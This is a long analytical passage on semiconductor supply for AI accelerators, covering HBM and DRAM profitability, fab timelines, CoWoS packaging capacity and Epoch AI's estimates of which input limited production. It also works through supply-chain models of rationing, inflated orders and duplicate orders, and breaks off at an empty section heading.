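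Micron's accounts also support this. In the quarter that ended in November 2025, its cloud memory unit, which includes HBM, had a gross margin of 66%, compared with 54% for its mobile and PC unit. Within about a year, the margin on consumer memory had reached 88%, according to the Tom's Hardware headline *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*.

No maker gave up HBM as a result, because they had already committed their 2026 volumes and HBM customers are also among the largest buyers of server memory. The change mattered more for additional wafers, which makers could now use for ordinary DRAM without losing money. SK hynix planned to expand both HBM and ordinary DRAM. It was raising HBM4 output at a new plant and expected its total DRAM shipments to grow by around 25% in the fourth quarter alone.

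Contracts for 2027 have restored part of the incentive to make HBM. SK hynix's finance chief said in October that the company had agreed on 2027 HBM prices and volumes, and that the profit gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM would narrow considerably (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"*). Micron expected the same after signing contracts for most of its 2027 HBM at much higher prices. Higher HBM prices can narrow the gap only if HBM was less profitable than ordinary DRAM, and neither company said the gap would close, so a forecast for 2027 shouldn't assume that all new DRAM capacity will go to HBM.

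Ordinary server memory seems to account for much of the supply that phones and PCs have lost, though the shortage is usually blamed on HBM. CSIS cites a projection that data centres will take about 70% of the world's memory output in 2026, whereas HBM takes 22% of DRAM wafers. The 70% may include flash storage, so the two shares aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that data centres are also taking a lot of ordinary memory.

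### Record profits and sold-out capacity

All three makers reported record results in autumn 2026. The SK hynix figures below come from *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026). The Samsung figures come from *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (Xinhua, 2026) and cover the company's whole chip division, including the foundry. The Micron figures come from *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'* (박, 2026).

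| | SK hynix | Samsung, chips | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter | July–September | July–September | June–August |
| Revenue | 104.6 trillion won | 147.1 trillion won | $54.2 billion |
| Operating profit | 83.3 trillion won | 106.5 trillion won | $43.8 billion |
| Operating margin | 80% | 72% | 81% |
| HBM for 2027 | Prices and volumes agreed | Sold out | Mostly under contract |

Very little of this growth came from selling more memory. Samsung's memory revenue was 336 trillion won in the first nine months of 2026, against 104 trillion in all of 2025, and its average selling price was about 270% higher, according to the company filing reported in *삼성전자, 3분기 누적 매출 500조 돌파…반도체 매출 314% 급증* (박, 2026). Revenue was 3.2 times the 2025 total and prices were 3.7 times as high, so Samsung sold about 87% of its 2025 volume in nine months, equivalent to growth of 16% a year. This estimate is rough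 because HBM's rising share of sales pushes up the average price, but it is consistent with Micron's forecast that the industry would ship about 20% more DRAM in 2026. Samsung's memory lines ran at 100% of their available time, so it had no idle equipment to turn on.

Claims to be sold out now reach much further ahead. In October 2025 SK hynix had agreed its HBM supply for one year and found buyers for all its other memory for the same period, according to StorageNewsletter's *SK hynix*. A year later it said its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029 and that customers had requested more than twice what it could supply. According to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*, signed long-term agreements cover just over half of capacity in 2027 and 2028, and the rest is demand still under negotiation. The 2029 claim is therefore a forecast that those negotiations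 will succeed.

The makers also disagree about how long the shortage will last. SK hynix expects it to last through 2030. Samsung expects supply to stay tight in 2028, while Micron expects 2027 and 2028 to be tighter than 2026, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026). All three may benefit from predicting a long shortage, because they are negotiating prices with customers who will hear these forecasts. Willy Shih, a Harvard Business School professor cited by Herbst, expects new plants to reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028 and warns that past memory booms have always ended when new supply arrived.

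### When new memory plants will open

CSIS estimates that a new memory plant costs $15–20 billion and takes several years to bring into operation. The dates below for Micron are the ones it gave in December 2025.

| Maker | Site | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | M15X, Cheongju | Full capacity by the end of 2026 |
| SK hynix | First fab at Yongin | Output to build up in 2027 |
| Micron | HBM packaging, Singapore | Meaningful output in 2027 |
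| Micron | First new Idaho fab | First wafers in mid-2027 |
| Micron | Second new Idaho fab | Operating by the end of 2028 |
| Micron | First New York fab | Supply from 2030 |

M15X is the only one of these plants that can supply much memory for accelerators shipped in the first half of 2027. First wafers from Idaho in mid-2027 would still need stacking, testing and qualification before packaging could begin, so little of that output is likely to reach customers in accelerators before 2028.

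Samsung plans to invest 76.8 trillion won in its chip division in 2026, about 91% of its total capital spending. That sum includes the foundry, so it can't be used in a memory forecast without adjustment. The new factory in Taylor, Texas, where Samsung has begun to install equipment, doesn't belong in the forecast either, because it will make logic chips.

SK hynix can also slow its expansion if demand weakens. It is bringing forward construction of the building shells at Yongin and at M17, another Cheongju site, but it will open the cleanrooms in stages and install equipment as demand requires. This is sensible for SK hynix given the memory industry's many gluts, but it means that a plant's opening date is a weak guide to its output.

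Even full plants may add less memory than their wafer numbers suggest. SK hynix told investors that more investment and more fabs don't equal more supply, because HBM takes a growing share of resources and finer processes no longer add as many bits as they used to. Suppose an ordinary wafer gives one unit of memory and an HBM wafer gives a third of a unit. If the industry starts 100 wafers, 22 of them for HBM, it produces 78 + 22/3, or 85.3 units. Next year it starts 110 wafers, 33 of them for HBM, but each HBM wafer now gives only a quarter of a unit. Output is 77 + 33/4, which is still 85.3 units. The industry has started 10% more wafers without producing more memory, and HBM output has risen by only 12.5% despite a 50% increase in HBM wafers. Finer processes would improve on this, and SK hynix still expects industry DRAM supply to grow by around 25% in 2027.

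### What phone and PC makers lost

Herbst reported that the research firm IDC expected smartphone shipments to fall by 16.7% in 2026, slightly more than the 10–15% fall in consumer devices that Chiam and colleagues had assumed in March. Apple reportedly cut its component orders for the iPhone 18 Pro models after raising their starting prices by $100.

It would be wrong to count this fall in phone sales as new memory in a forecast of HBM supply. Phone makers are selling fewer phones partly because the memory has already gone elsewhere or become too expensive. Chiam and colleagues also believed that Samsung and probably its rivals had planned for a drop of 10–15%. If so, their HBM forecasts already include most of the wafers that such a drop would free.

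The cost per device can be large. Micron said that 59% of flagship phones shipped in the third quarter of 2025 had 12 GB of DRAM. At the DDR5 prices Herbst reported, the price of 12 GB rose from about $52 to $288 in eleven months, and the price of the 16 GB in a typical laptop rose from $70 to $384. Phones use a different type of DRAM and large manufacturers negotiate their own prices, so these figures show only the scale of the problem. A $100 rise in the price of a device would cover less than half of either increase. Herbst expected some makers to keep the old price and put less memory in the machine, a loss that shipment figures don't show.

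The evidence for PCs is thinner. Micron warned in December 2025 that memory supply might limit some PC shipments in 2026, and its mobile and PC unit was later the company's only unit to ship less memory than in the previous quarter, according to Tom's Hardware.

Samsung both sells memory and buys it for its own devices. 박 (2026) reported in *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조* that the company's mobile and network business lost 0.6 trillion won in the third quarter while its memory business set records. The report did not give a reason for the loss, but expensive memory is a more plausible cause than customers leaving for rivals, because Samsung's share of the smartphone market had grown from 19.2% in 2025 to 22.1%. Smaller buyers have less to offset such losses. In June 2026 a coalition of American trade associations, whose members include carmakers, telecoms companies and makers of medical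 devices, asked the Trump administration to act on the shortage.

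## Finding which input limits production

An accelerator needs logic dies, memory and packaging together, so the scarcest of them sets the total:

finished accelerators = the smallest of (logic limit, memory limit, packaging limit)

The rule works only if an analyst counts every input for the same products and the same months of production. For 2026, AI's N3 wafers are enough for between 4.2 and 14.6 million Rubins, and the year's HBM is enough for about 15 million, so logic seems tighter than memory. But the HBM also has to supply Blackwell and other accelerators whose logic is made on older processes, and the N3 count leaves those out.

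### What one more unit of each input is worth

Suppose that in one month a designer receives 10,000 N3 wafers, 1.6 million HBM stacks, and enough packaging capacity for 15,000 wafers. Each N3 wafer gives 22.4 accelerators, as before. Each accelerator takes eight stacks, and 16 accelerators fit on a packaging wafer. For simplicity, nothing fails in packaging.

| Change | Logic allows | Memory allows | Packaging allows | Finished |
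|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 224,000 | 200,000 | 240,000 | 200,000 |
| 5,000 more packaging wafers | 224,000 | 200,000 | 320,000 | 200,000 |
| 1,000 more N3 wafers | 246,400 | 200,000 | 240,000 | 200,000 |
| 160,000 more HBM stacks | 224,000 | 220,000 | 240,000 | 220,000 |
| 320,000 more HBM stacks | 224,000 | 240,000 | 240,000 | 224,000 |

Expanding packaging by a third adds no accelerators, because memory limits production. One more HBM stack adds an eighth of an accelerator. If an accelerator sells for $30,000 and everything in it except the memory costs $4,000, the designer could pay up to $26,000 for eight stacks, or $3,250 each. An extra N3 wafer is worth nothing to the designer that month, unless it can store the dies or pass the wafer to someone else.

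Economists call this marginal value a shadow price, and a small change in supply can shift it sharply. Once the designer has 1,792,000 stacks, it has enough memory for all its logic dies, so another stack adds no value. An extra N3 wafer then adds 22 accelerators, which together sell for about $670,000 before subtracting memory and packaging costs.

Applying the rule to industry totals gives too high a figure. Suppose one designer has logic for 100,000 accelerators and memory for 60,000, while another has logic for 60,000 and memory for 100,000. Together they have enough of each for 160,000 accelerators, but they can finish only 120,000 unless they trade. Trading is hard because a logic die suits only its own designer's product and each customer has to qualify HBM separately. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) describes a similar situation that year,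 in which Nvidia had reserved wafers, packaging, memory and substrate materials early, while late orders for critical components were holding Google back.

### How CoWoS packaging works

The name "chip on wafer on substrate" gives the order of the work:

1. TSMC makes a wafer of interposers, thin layers of silicon that carry wiring.
2. It places tested logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on the interposers and bonds them through thousands of tiny solder bumps.
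3. It fills the gaps with resin and cuts the wafer into separate units.
4. It mounts each unit on a substrate, a small multilayer board that spreads the fine connections far enough apart for an ordinary circuit board.
5. It tests the finished package.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that conventional packaging can't fit enough connections between logic and memory. The industry measures CoWoS capacity in interposer wafers per month. These wafers are separate from the N3 wafers that hold the logic.

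Blackwell uses a newer version, CoWoS-L, which replaces the single sheet of silicon with small silicon bridges set in another material. CoWoS-L had yield problems until late 2024. By August 2026, He Jun, TSMC's vice-president for advanced packaging, was reporting yields above 98% on very large packages, according to Wallstreetcn's *TSMC's "Mr. CoWoS"* (2026).

Packages have been getting larger, which uses up capacity faster. Engineers measure their size in reticles, and one reticle is the largest area that a single exposure can cover, about 858 mm². The counts below assume square interposers on a regular grid and an unusable rim of 3 mm.

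| Interposer area | Length of side | Interposers per wafer | Packages from 100,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 reticles | 51 mm | 16 | 1.6 million |
| 5.5 reticles | 69 mm | 9 | 900,000 |
| 9 reticles | 88 mm | 5 | 500,000 |
| 14 reticles | 110 mm | 2 | 200,000 |

Between the first row and the last, the area grows less than fivefold but the number of packages falls eightfold, because large squares fit badly on a round wafer. (Three narrow rectangles might fit in the last case.) A larger package also holds more silicon, so computing power falls less than the number of packages does.

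TSMC is already producing the 5.5-reticle size and expects the 14-reticle size before 2029. To reduce the waste, it is developing CoPoS, which uses rectangular panels instead of round wafers. According to 张, Wei told investors in October that CoPoS was a way to control future costs. Pilot production isn't due until mid-2027, so panels won't relieve the present shortage.

Designers can also use other packaging suppliers. Companies that specialise in assembly and testing, such as Amkor and ASE's subsidiary SPIL, already take some CoWoS work. Chiam and colleagues noted that Nvidia went to Amkor to package H200 GPUs intended for China. Intel offers a different method, EMIB, which embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate where two dies meet and so needs no large interposer. Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPU programmes are adopting it to different degrees. EMIB still needs a substrate, so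 it doesn't help if substrates run short.

### Epoch AI's estimates for 2025

Epoch AI has done the most detailed public study of which input limited production. It estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, measuring HBM by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. It concluded that packaging and memory had been the main limits. Epoch AI's fuller *Methodology* gives slightly lower figures of about 87% for CoWoS, 90% for HBM and 10% for logic.

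Epoch AI estimated the supply of each input differently. For logic, it divided TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated wafer price. In the fourth quarter of 2025, N3 revenue of $8.01 billion at $20,000 per wafer gives about 400,000 wafers. Dividing that by TSMC's assumed 90% share of world capacity gives a world supply of 445,000. SemiAnalysis put TSMC's N3 shipments that quarter at 385,000 wafers, about 4% below Epoch AI's estimate for TSMC.

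For CoWoS, Epoch AI took analysts' estimates of capacity at the end of each year and assumed steady growth in between. Capacity rose from about 37,500 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 70,000 a month at the end of 2025, which averages to 53,750 a month, or 645,000 for the year. For HBM, Epoch AI worked in dollars instead of gigabytes because Micron had published an estimate of $35 billion for the 2025 market.

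On the demand side, it began with the number of accelerators sold, which it inferred mostly from company revenue and estimated prices. It then moved each sale back by the production lags. The fuller version shortens the logic lag from 16 weeks to about 10 and counts a wafer when TSMC completes it, to match the revenue figures. Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives 12 weeks, so the lag is plainly uncertain. Epoch AI also added chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not sold, including those that export controls had blocked. Finally, it converted chips into inputs. For packaging, the formula is:

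CoWoS wafers = accelerators ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

Almost every number in this calculation is an estimate, so Epoch AI gave each one a range. It then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing a random value from each range and calculating the shares 10,000 times. Epoch AI uses the median result as its estimate and the middle 90% of results as its uncertainty interval. The interval reflects only the uncertainty in those ranges, so the true figure could fall outside it if the method is wrong.

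Some outside checks support Epoch AI's estimates. Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20 GPUs after the United States restricted their export in April 2025. Epoch AI divided this by its estimate of what an H20 costs to make and got 600,000 to 700,000 units, the same range as separate reports. Its estimate of 55,000 CoWoS wafers for AMD is close to JP Morgan's 52,000. It estimates 81,000 wafers for Google. JP Morgan estimates 96,000 for Broadcom, Google's chip partner, but that figure may include work for other customers. Epoch AI also checks its results against market shares from the website SemiWiki, but SemiWiki supplied some of the model's capacity figures, so that agreement is weaker evidence.

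Epoch AI lists several weaknesses in its study. Companies report revenue by division, which makes unit numbers uncertain, especially when two generations are on sale at once. Die sizes, yields and packages per wafer are estimates too. The study doesn't model stocks of chips and parts for Google and Amazon, so it probably understates their use. Epoch AI trusts its annual figures more than its quarterly ones.

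A high share shows that an input has few other uses, but the input may still be plentiful. If a type of screw were used only in accelerators, AI designers would buy 100% of the supply, even if the factory could make many more. The quarterly estimates are more useful because they show how much spare capacity was left.

| Share used by the four designers | CoWoS | HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 98% | 64% |
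| First quarter of 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 84% | 97% |

The CoWoS column suggests that packaging limited production around the end of 2024 and became less of a constraint afterwards. TSMC's CoWoS lines package little besides AI accelerators, so the 16% of capacity not used for them at the end of 2025 probably included some spare capacity. The HBM column is harder to interpret. The 36% of HBM that didn't go into accelerators in late 2024 wasn't idle, because Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM before American export controls began that December.

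The 97% for late 2025 also includes stockpiled memory, so it somewhat overstates how much HBM went straight into accelerators. On Epoch AI's central assumptions, Nvidia added about $1 billion of HBM to its stocks that quarter, or 9% of the market. Without that purchase, the four designers' share would have been about 88%. Memory was still very tight by the end of 2025, and Nvidia may have been right to expect a shortage later, but production didn't yet need the memory it stockpiled.

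### Why N3 became the scarcest input in 2026

In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues called N3 capacity one of the biggest constraints on AI computing, if not the biggest. SemiAnalysis's figure for AI's share of N3 in 2026 is just under 60%, including host processors and networking chips. Epoch AI's finding that AI designers used only about a tenth of advanced logic need not contradict this, because it is for 2025 and covers all 3- to 5-nanometre wafers, most of which weren't N3.

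Putting both on one scale removes much of the difference. If TSMC kept making N3 wafers at the rate SemiAnalysis estimated for late 2025, it would make 1.54 million in 2026, about 900,000 of them for AI. Epoch AI's quarterly figures for 2025 add up to 3.8 million wafers across the 3- and 5-nanometre families. AI's N3 wafers would be nearly a quarter of that total, compared with a tenth the year before. The rest of the change comes from the designers' shared move to N3.

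Logic had been what Epoch AI calls a "softer constraint" before that, because AI designers could outbid phone makers for existing wafers instead of waiting for new factories. Outbidding others adds less supply as AI's share of wafers rises. If AI designers have 10% of the wafers, they can double their supply by taking 11% of everyone else's. If they have 60%, they must take 30% of everyone else's to increase their supply by 20%. At the 86% share that SemiAnalysis expects for N3 in 2027, taking all the remaining wafers would increase their supply by only 16%.

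### Packaging in 2026

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so these figures are all outside estimates. The June figures come from institutional investors quoted in Taiwan's *Economic Daily News* and relayed in TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026). The 2027 figure is market talk that Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*.

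| Date | TSMC's CoWoS wafers per month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2026 | 90,000–110,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2026, estimated in June | 120,000–140,000 | Investors, via TrendForce |
| 2027 | At least 200,000 | Chen |

The higher estimate for 2026 seems more likely. He Jun said that capacity had doubled three years in a row, and doubling 70,000 gives 140,000. The higher estimate also fits the figure for 2027. TrendForce's own analysts expect TSMC to expand CoWoS by more than 60% by then, and a 60% increase from 130,000 gives 208,000. The investors expected outside packaging firms to add another 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month.

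Packaging could grow this fast partly because its tools arrive in about seven to nine months, while a new fab takes two to three years. The investors put the gap between CoWoS supply and demand at around 20% in June and expected it to shrink to 10% by the end of the year. If the gap is the share of demand that TSMC and its partners can't meet, buyers wanted about 25% more than was available in June and would want about 11% more in December.

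Other accounts seem to contradict one another, but they are all consistent with a small gap between CoWoS supply and demand. If demand is 11% above supply, TSMC is close to meeting it but has no spare packaging capacity. Chiam and colleagues described CoWoS in March as tight but easing. In July, Wei called it "extremely tight" when asked about competition from EMIB, according to Wang (2026), in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*. According to Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, He Jun said in August that supply was very close to demand, yet CoWoS was still short in September.

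Chiam and colleagues pointed out that TSMC plans its packaging capacity around the number of N3 wafers it can make, since extra packaging lines would have no dies to package. Full CoWoS packaging lines therefore don't show that more packaging would produce more accelerators.

Price is also a poor guide to which input limits production. In October TSMC was considering an increase of up to 20% for CoWoS, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. Epoch AI puts the price of a CoWoS-L wafer at $17,000. With 16 packages per wafer, that is about $1,060 per package, and a 20% increase would add about $210. Few buyers would give up a $30,000 accelerator over that. Packaging probably limited the four designers' output at the end of 2024, yet it made up only 18% of their component spending that year.

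### Memory, tools and smaller parts

Memory remained short throughout 2026. In November, Michael Parekh's newsletter quoted a report by The Information that TSMC had begun planning to make 3D DRAM, a type of advanced memory, at Nvidia's request. Nvidia evidently doesn't expect the existing makers to catch up soon, though the plans are too early to add to near-term supply.

Public figures are not enough to determine whether N3 wafers or HBM will limit production more in late 2026, because estimates of Rubins per wafer differ by a factor of 3.5. The main limit probably also depends on the product. Blackwell doesn't need N3 wafers, so it is more likely than Rubin to be limited by memory or packaging.

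When ASML or Lam Research delivers a chipmaking tool late, this month's output doesn't change, but next year's logic or packaging limit will be lower. A forecaster should subtract the lost capacity from the forecast for that year. Adding tools to the rule as a fourth input would count the same shortage twice.

Substrates should be listed separately because a CoWoS package can't be finished without one. TrendForce reported shortages of substrates and of T-glass, a glass cloth that keeps them from warping. He Jun expected the shortage of substrates made with ABF, an insulating film, to become the second worst in advanced packaging, after memory. Larger packages need larger substrates, so demand for substrate material can rise even when the number of accelerators doesn't.

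Broadcom has named optical components and circuit boards as further limits, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity*. Optical parts carry data between machines, so a missing one delays a working cluster but need not stop TSMC from packaging the accelerator. These parts should be included in an estimate of how many complete systems will ship, but are better left out of a count of accelerators.

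### Why electric power is a separate limit

Data-centre power limits how many accelerators can run, but factories can keep making them when power is short. Suppose factories make 200,000 accelerators in a month and each needs 2 kilowatts, including cooling, for a total of 400 megawatts. If data centres can add only 300 megawatts that month, 150,000 accelerators can run and 50,000 have to wait, but production is still 200,000.

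Export rules can separate production from use in the same way. Nvidia held about 700,000 finished H200s at the end of 2025, probably to sell in China once it had permission, according to a Reuters report that Epoch AI cites. Those chips had already used logic, memory and packaging. If chips wait long enough for power, buyers will postpone new orders, and the power shortage will then look like weaker demand for accelerators.

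### A packaging forecast that failed

In mid-2025 DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher with a research arm, thought it relatively unlikely that CoWoS and similar packaging would be in short supply in 2026. It expected American export restrictions to cut accelerator sales to China sharply and Nvidia's orders to weaken, while TSMC, Amkor and the Chinese firm SJ Semiconductor added capacity. It forecast that TSMC would reach 88,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026, 26% more than a year earlier.

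The capacity figure can be checked, even though one bad outcome doesn't prove that a low probability was wrong. The starting point was good, since 88,000 is 26% above 70,000, the middle of Epoch AI's range for the end of 2025. The growth forecast was far too low. By June 2026 investors expected 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month, and they still expected demand to exceed supply. If a 10% gap remained at 120,000, buyers wanted at least 133,000, about 50% more than the 88,000 that DIGITIMES had thought would probably be enough.

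The forecast was more reasonable when DIGITIMES made it. Epoch AI's estimates show the four designers' share of CoWoS falling from 99% to 83% in the second quarter of 2025, and stocks of the older CoWoS-S were building up. DIGITIMES seems to have mistaken a pause for a trend. It may also have given too much weight to the loss of the Chinese market. When buyers want 125 units and the seller has 100, losing a customer who wanted 15 still leaves the seller 10 short.

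A forecaster can guard against this by calculating how much demand would have to grow to reverse the conclusion. If supply and demand were roughly balanced at the end of 2025, demand could grow only 26% before exceeding the capacity DIGITIMES forecast. CoWoS capacity grew about 2.6-fold in 2024, and customers used nearly all of it.

The same test applies to forecasts that the shortage will last. By June 2026, DIGITIMES was reporting that CoWoS faced a prolonged shortage (Chen, 2026, *AI hands foundries pricing power*). Suppose TSMC ends 2026 with capacity for 130,000 wafers a month, 10% short of the roughly 144,000 wafers buyers want. If capacity reaches 200,000 in 2027, demand has to grow by another 39% for packaging to stay short.

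## How buyers' orders change when they expect to be rationed

The earlier example of rationing assumed that buyers order exactly what they want. In a real shortage they have a reason to order more.

### Why buyers order more than they want

Suppose a seller has 100 accelerators and divides them in proportion to orders. Two buyers, A and B, want 80 each. If both order 80, each receives 50. If A orders 120 and B still orders 80, A has ordered 60% of the total, so A receives 60 and B receives 40. B can recover its loss by ordering 120 too. Each then receives 50 again, but orders now total 240 units when true demand is 160.

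If both buyers know that supply will be exactly 100, they have no reason to stop at any particular order size. A's best reply to any order from B is to order four times as much, which gets A four-fifths of the supply, the 80 units it wants. B's best reply is likewise to order four times as much as A, and they can't both do so. A Nash equilibrium is a set of orders that no buyer would gain by changing alone, and this game has none. Lariviere and Cachon (1999) found in *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity* that a buyer in such a game can justify any order above its real need, however large.

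In practice, the risk of receiving everything they ordered restrains buyers. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) includes this risk in a model called the rationing game. Several identical buyers place orders before anyone knows how much the seller will produce. If output falls short, the seller divides it in proportion to orders. If output is sufficient, each buyer gets its whole order, including the units it added only to improve its share. A buyer loses p for each unit it lacks and h for each unit left over.

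In the two-buyer example, let p be $20,000 and h be $10,000. Let s be the chance that supply is only 100, and assume that otherwise the seller can fill any order. If both buyers order z units, adding one more unit to A's order raises its allocation in a shortage by 25/z. A stops adding units when the expected gain equals the expected cost:

s × p × 25/z = (1 − s) × h

With these costs, z = 50s/(1 − s), except that neither buyer orders less than the 80 it wants.

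| Chance of a shortage | Each buyer orders | Order book | Each receives in a shortage | Each buyer's surplus if supply is ample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80 | 160 | 50 | 0 |
| 70% | 117 | 233 | 50 | 37 |
| 80% | 200 | 400 | 50 | 120 |
| 90% | 450 | 900 | 50 | 370 |

True demand is 160 in every row. The order book grows more than fivefold only because the buyers become more confident that there will be a shortage. Neither gains from this, since each still receives 50 when supply is short. (The last row is extreme, because it requires a seller who may have only 100 units to be able to supply 900.)

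Lee and colleagues proved a more general result for buyers who are also unsure of their own sales. Without rationing, such a buyer orders enough to cover its sales with probability p/(p + h), which is two-thirds with the costs above. In the rationing game it orders at least that much, and more under mild conditions. Orders stay close to real needs in quiet periods and rise above them in busy ones, so they swing more than demand does. Lee and colleagues call this amplification the bullwhip effect. It can grow from one tier of the supply chain to the next, because a wholesaler that fears a shortage inflates its order to the manufacturer while its customers inflate their orders to the wholesaler.

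Buyers who only fear a shortage have the same reason to inflate their orders as buyers in a real one. Lee and colleagues therefore advised sellers to tell customers how much they can produce. They also described contracts that limit how much a buyer can reduce its forecast. In one common form, the buyer gives a forecast 18 weeks before delivery, may change it by up to 30% four weeks later and by up to 15% four weeks after that, and must then buy the final amount. A buyer that wants 80 units can initially forecast at most 134, because cuts of 30% and then 15% bring 134 down to 80.

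### What other allocation rules do

Under equal division, any buyer that orders less than an equal share receives its full order, and the others split the rest equally. In the example, A receives 50 whether it orders 80 or 120. Lariviere and Cachon showed that this rule always has exactly one equilibrium, in which every buyer orders what it wants.

Allocating supply in proportion to past sales also means that the size of a buyer's current order doesn't affect how much it gets, as long as it orders at least its allotment. Lee and colleagues recommended this rule and reported that General Motors, Texas Instruments and Hewlett-Packard used it for products in short supply. The table assumes that B orders 80 and that A made 60% of past purchases.

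| Rule | A orders 80 | A orders 120 | How A could get more |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to orders | 50 | 60 | Order more |
| Equal division | 50 | 50 | Order through a second company |
| Past sales | 60 | 60 | Buy more before the shortage |
| First come, first served, A first | 80 | 100, of which 20 are surplus | No need |
| First come, first served, B first | 20 | 20 | Order earlier |

Only proportional division rewards a larger order, but buyers can gain under the other rules in other ways. Equal division treats a company that wants 80,000 accelerators the same as one that wants 8,000, so the largest customers are unlikely to accept it. A seller could fix unequal shares in advance, but it would have to estimate each buyer's size without relying on current orders.

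Allocation by past sales moves the distortion to an earlier period. Cachon and Lariviere studied this rule in *Capacity Allocation Using Past Sales* (1999). Car makers call it "turn-and-earn" because a dealer earns its next car by selling one now. The model has two periods and two dealers who don't compete for customers. Demand is weak in the first period and may be strong in the second. The dealer that sells more in the first period gets the larger share of capacity in the second.

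In one version of the model, the factory can make 400 units per period and charges $300 for each. A dealer that sells q units gets a price of $600 − q in the weak period and $1,000 − q in a strong one, and the chance of a strong second period is 40%. If the factory reserves half its capacity for each dealer, each sells 150 units in the weak period, which maximizes its profit for that period. Under turn-and-earn, each sells 180 to protect its future share. Because both sell more, neither gains share, and each still receives 200 units if demand is strong. In the weak period, the factory collects an extra $18,000 and each dealer earns $900 less.

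The result depends on how tight capacity is. If the factory can already sell everything it makes in both periods, turn-and-earn gains it nothing. It may still hurt dealers who can store goods, because it pushes them to sell units in the weak period that would have earned more in the strong one. When a seller allocates by past purchases, sales from before the shortage may overstate what buyers needed, because some buyers may have bought extra to earn a larger share later.

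### When a seller benefits from inflated orders

A seller might not choose an allocation rule that keeps buyers honest, even though inflated orders are misleading. *Capacity Choice and Allocation* (Cachon and Lariviere, 1999) explains that inflated orders can raise the seller's sales when supply turns out to be ample, which makes a larger factory worth building.

In the two-buyer example with an 80% chance of a shortage, proportional division leads each buyer to order 200 units. If the orders are binding, the seller expects to sell 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 400 = 160 units. Under equal division, each buyer orders 80, and the seller expects to sell 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 160 = 112. Proportional division raises expected sales by 43%, but each buyer bears an expected cost of $240,000 for units it doesn't want.

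Buyers may still benefit if the seller responds by adding enough capacity. In a car-dealer model where the seller chooses both price and capacity, the dealers did better under turn-and-earn in 4 of 36 numerical cases. The seller did better in 19, and its profit rose by more than half in four of those. The combined profit of seller and dealers fell in three cases.

A seller gains from inflated orders only if buyers have to take what they order. If buyers can cancel for free, the extra orders add no sales when supply is ample, and they make planning harder. A seller that tolerates inflated orders but demands prepayment may therefore be acting sensibly, and its tolerance doesn't show that it believes the orders reflect real demand.

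### Duplicate orders

A buyer can also make demand look higher than it is by ordering the same unit from two sellers. *The Impact of Duplicate Orders on Demand Estimation and Capacity Investment* (Armony and Plambeck, 2005) models a manufacturer with two distributors. A customer who finds one distributor out of stock sometimes tries the other. If that one is also out, the customer orders from both and cancels the other order when one arrives. Customers who wait too long cancel all their orders.

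A manufacturer that doesn't know some orders are duplicates overestimates both how many customers it has and how readily they cancel. Suppose 100 customers a week each want one unit, and the factory makes 100 a week but has a standing backlog. If 30 of them order from two distributors and later cancel the extra order, the manufacturer sees 130 orders and 30 cancellations. It seems to be losing 23% of its customers to delay, but all 100 wait and buy.

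If the manufacturer expands to 130 units a week to win back those customers, the backlog clears, customers stop placing duplicate orders, and orders fall to 100. Demand hasn't changed, but 30 units of weekly capacity now stand idle. Armony and Plambeck found that when demand is stable, a manufacturer that ignores duplicates builds too much capacity in the long run.

In the short run, a manufacturer may build too little capacity, probably because it wrongly thinks its customers are impatient. Patient customers form a queue that keeps a factory busy through quiet weeks. A manufacturer that doesn't expect this queue will underestimate how profitable new capacity would be. Correcting only its demand estimate would therefore leave the capacity decision wrong.

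Armony and Plambeck were thinking of Cisco, the network equipment maker, which wrote off $2.2 billion of inventory in 2001. They argued that estimation errors contributed to the write-off, along with the economic downturn. There is little direct evidence that Cisco had many duplicate orders. Bray, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect*, traced it to a newspaper quotation from Cisco's chief strategy officer: "We knew there were multiple orders. We just didn't know the magnitude."

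In the accelerator market, the closest parallel to duplicate ordering is an AI developer that two cloud companies both count as a future tenant, especially if it has asked both for the same capacity. Ordering from both Nvidia and AMD is a less exact parallel, because software written for one company's chips needs work before it runs well on the other's, and a buyer may want some of each.

### How people order in experiments

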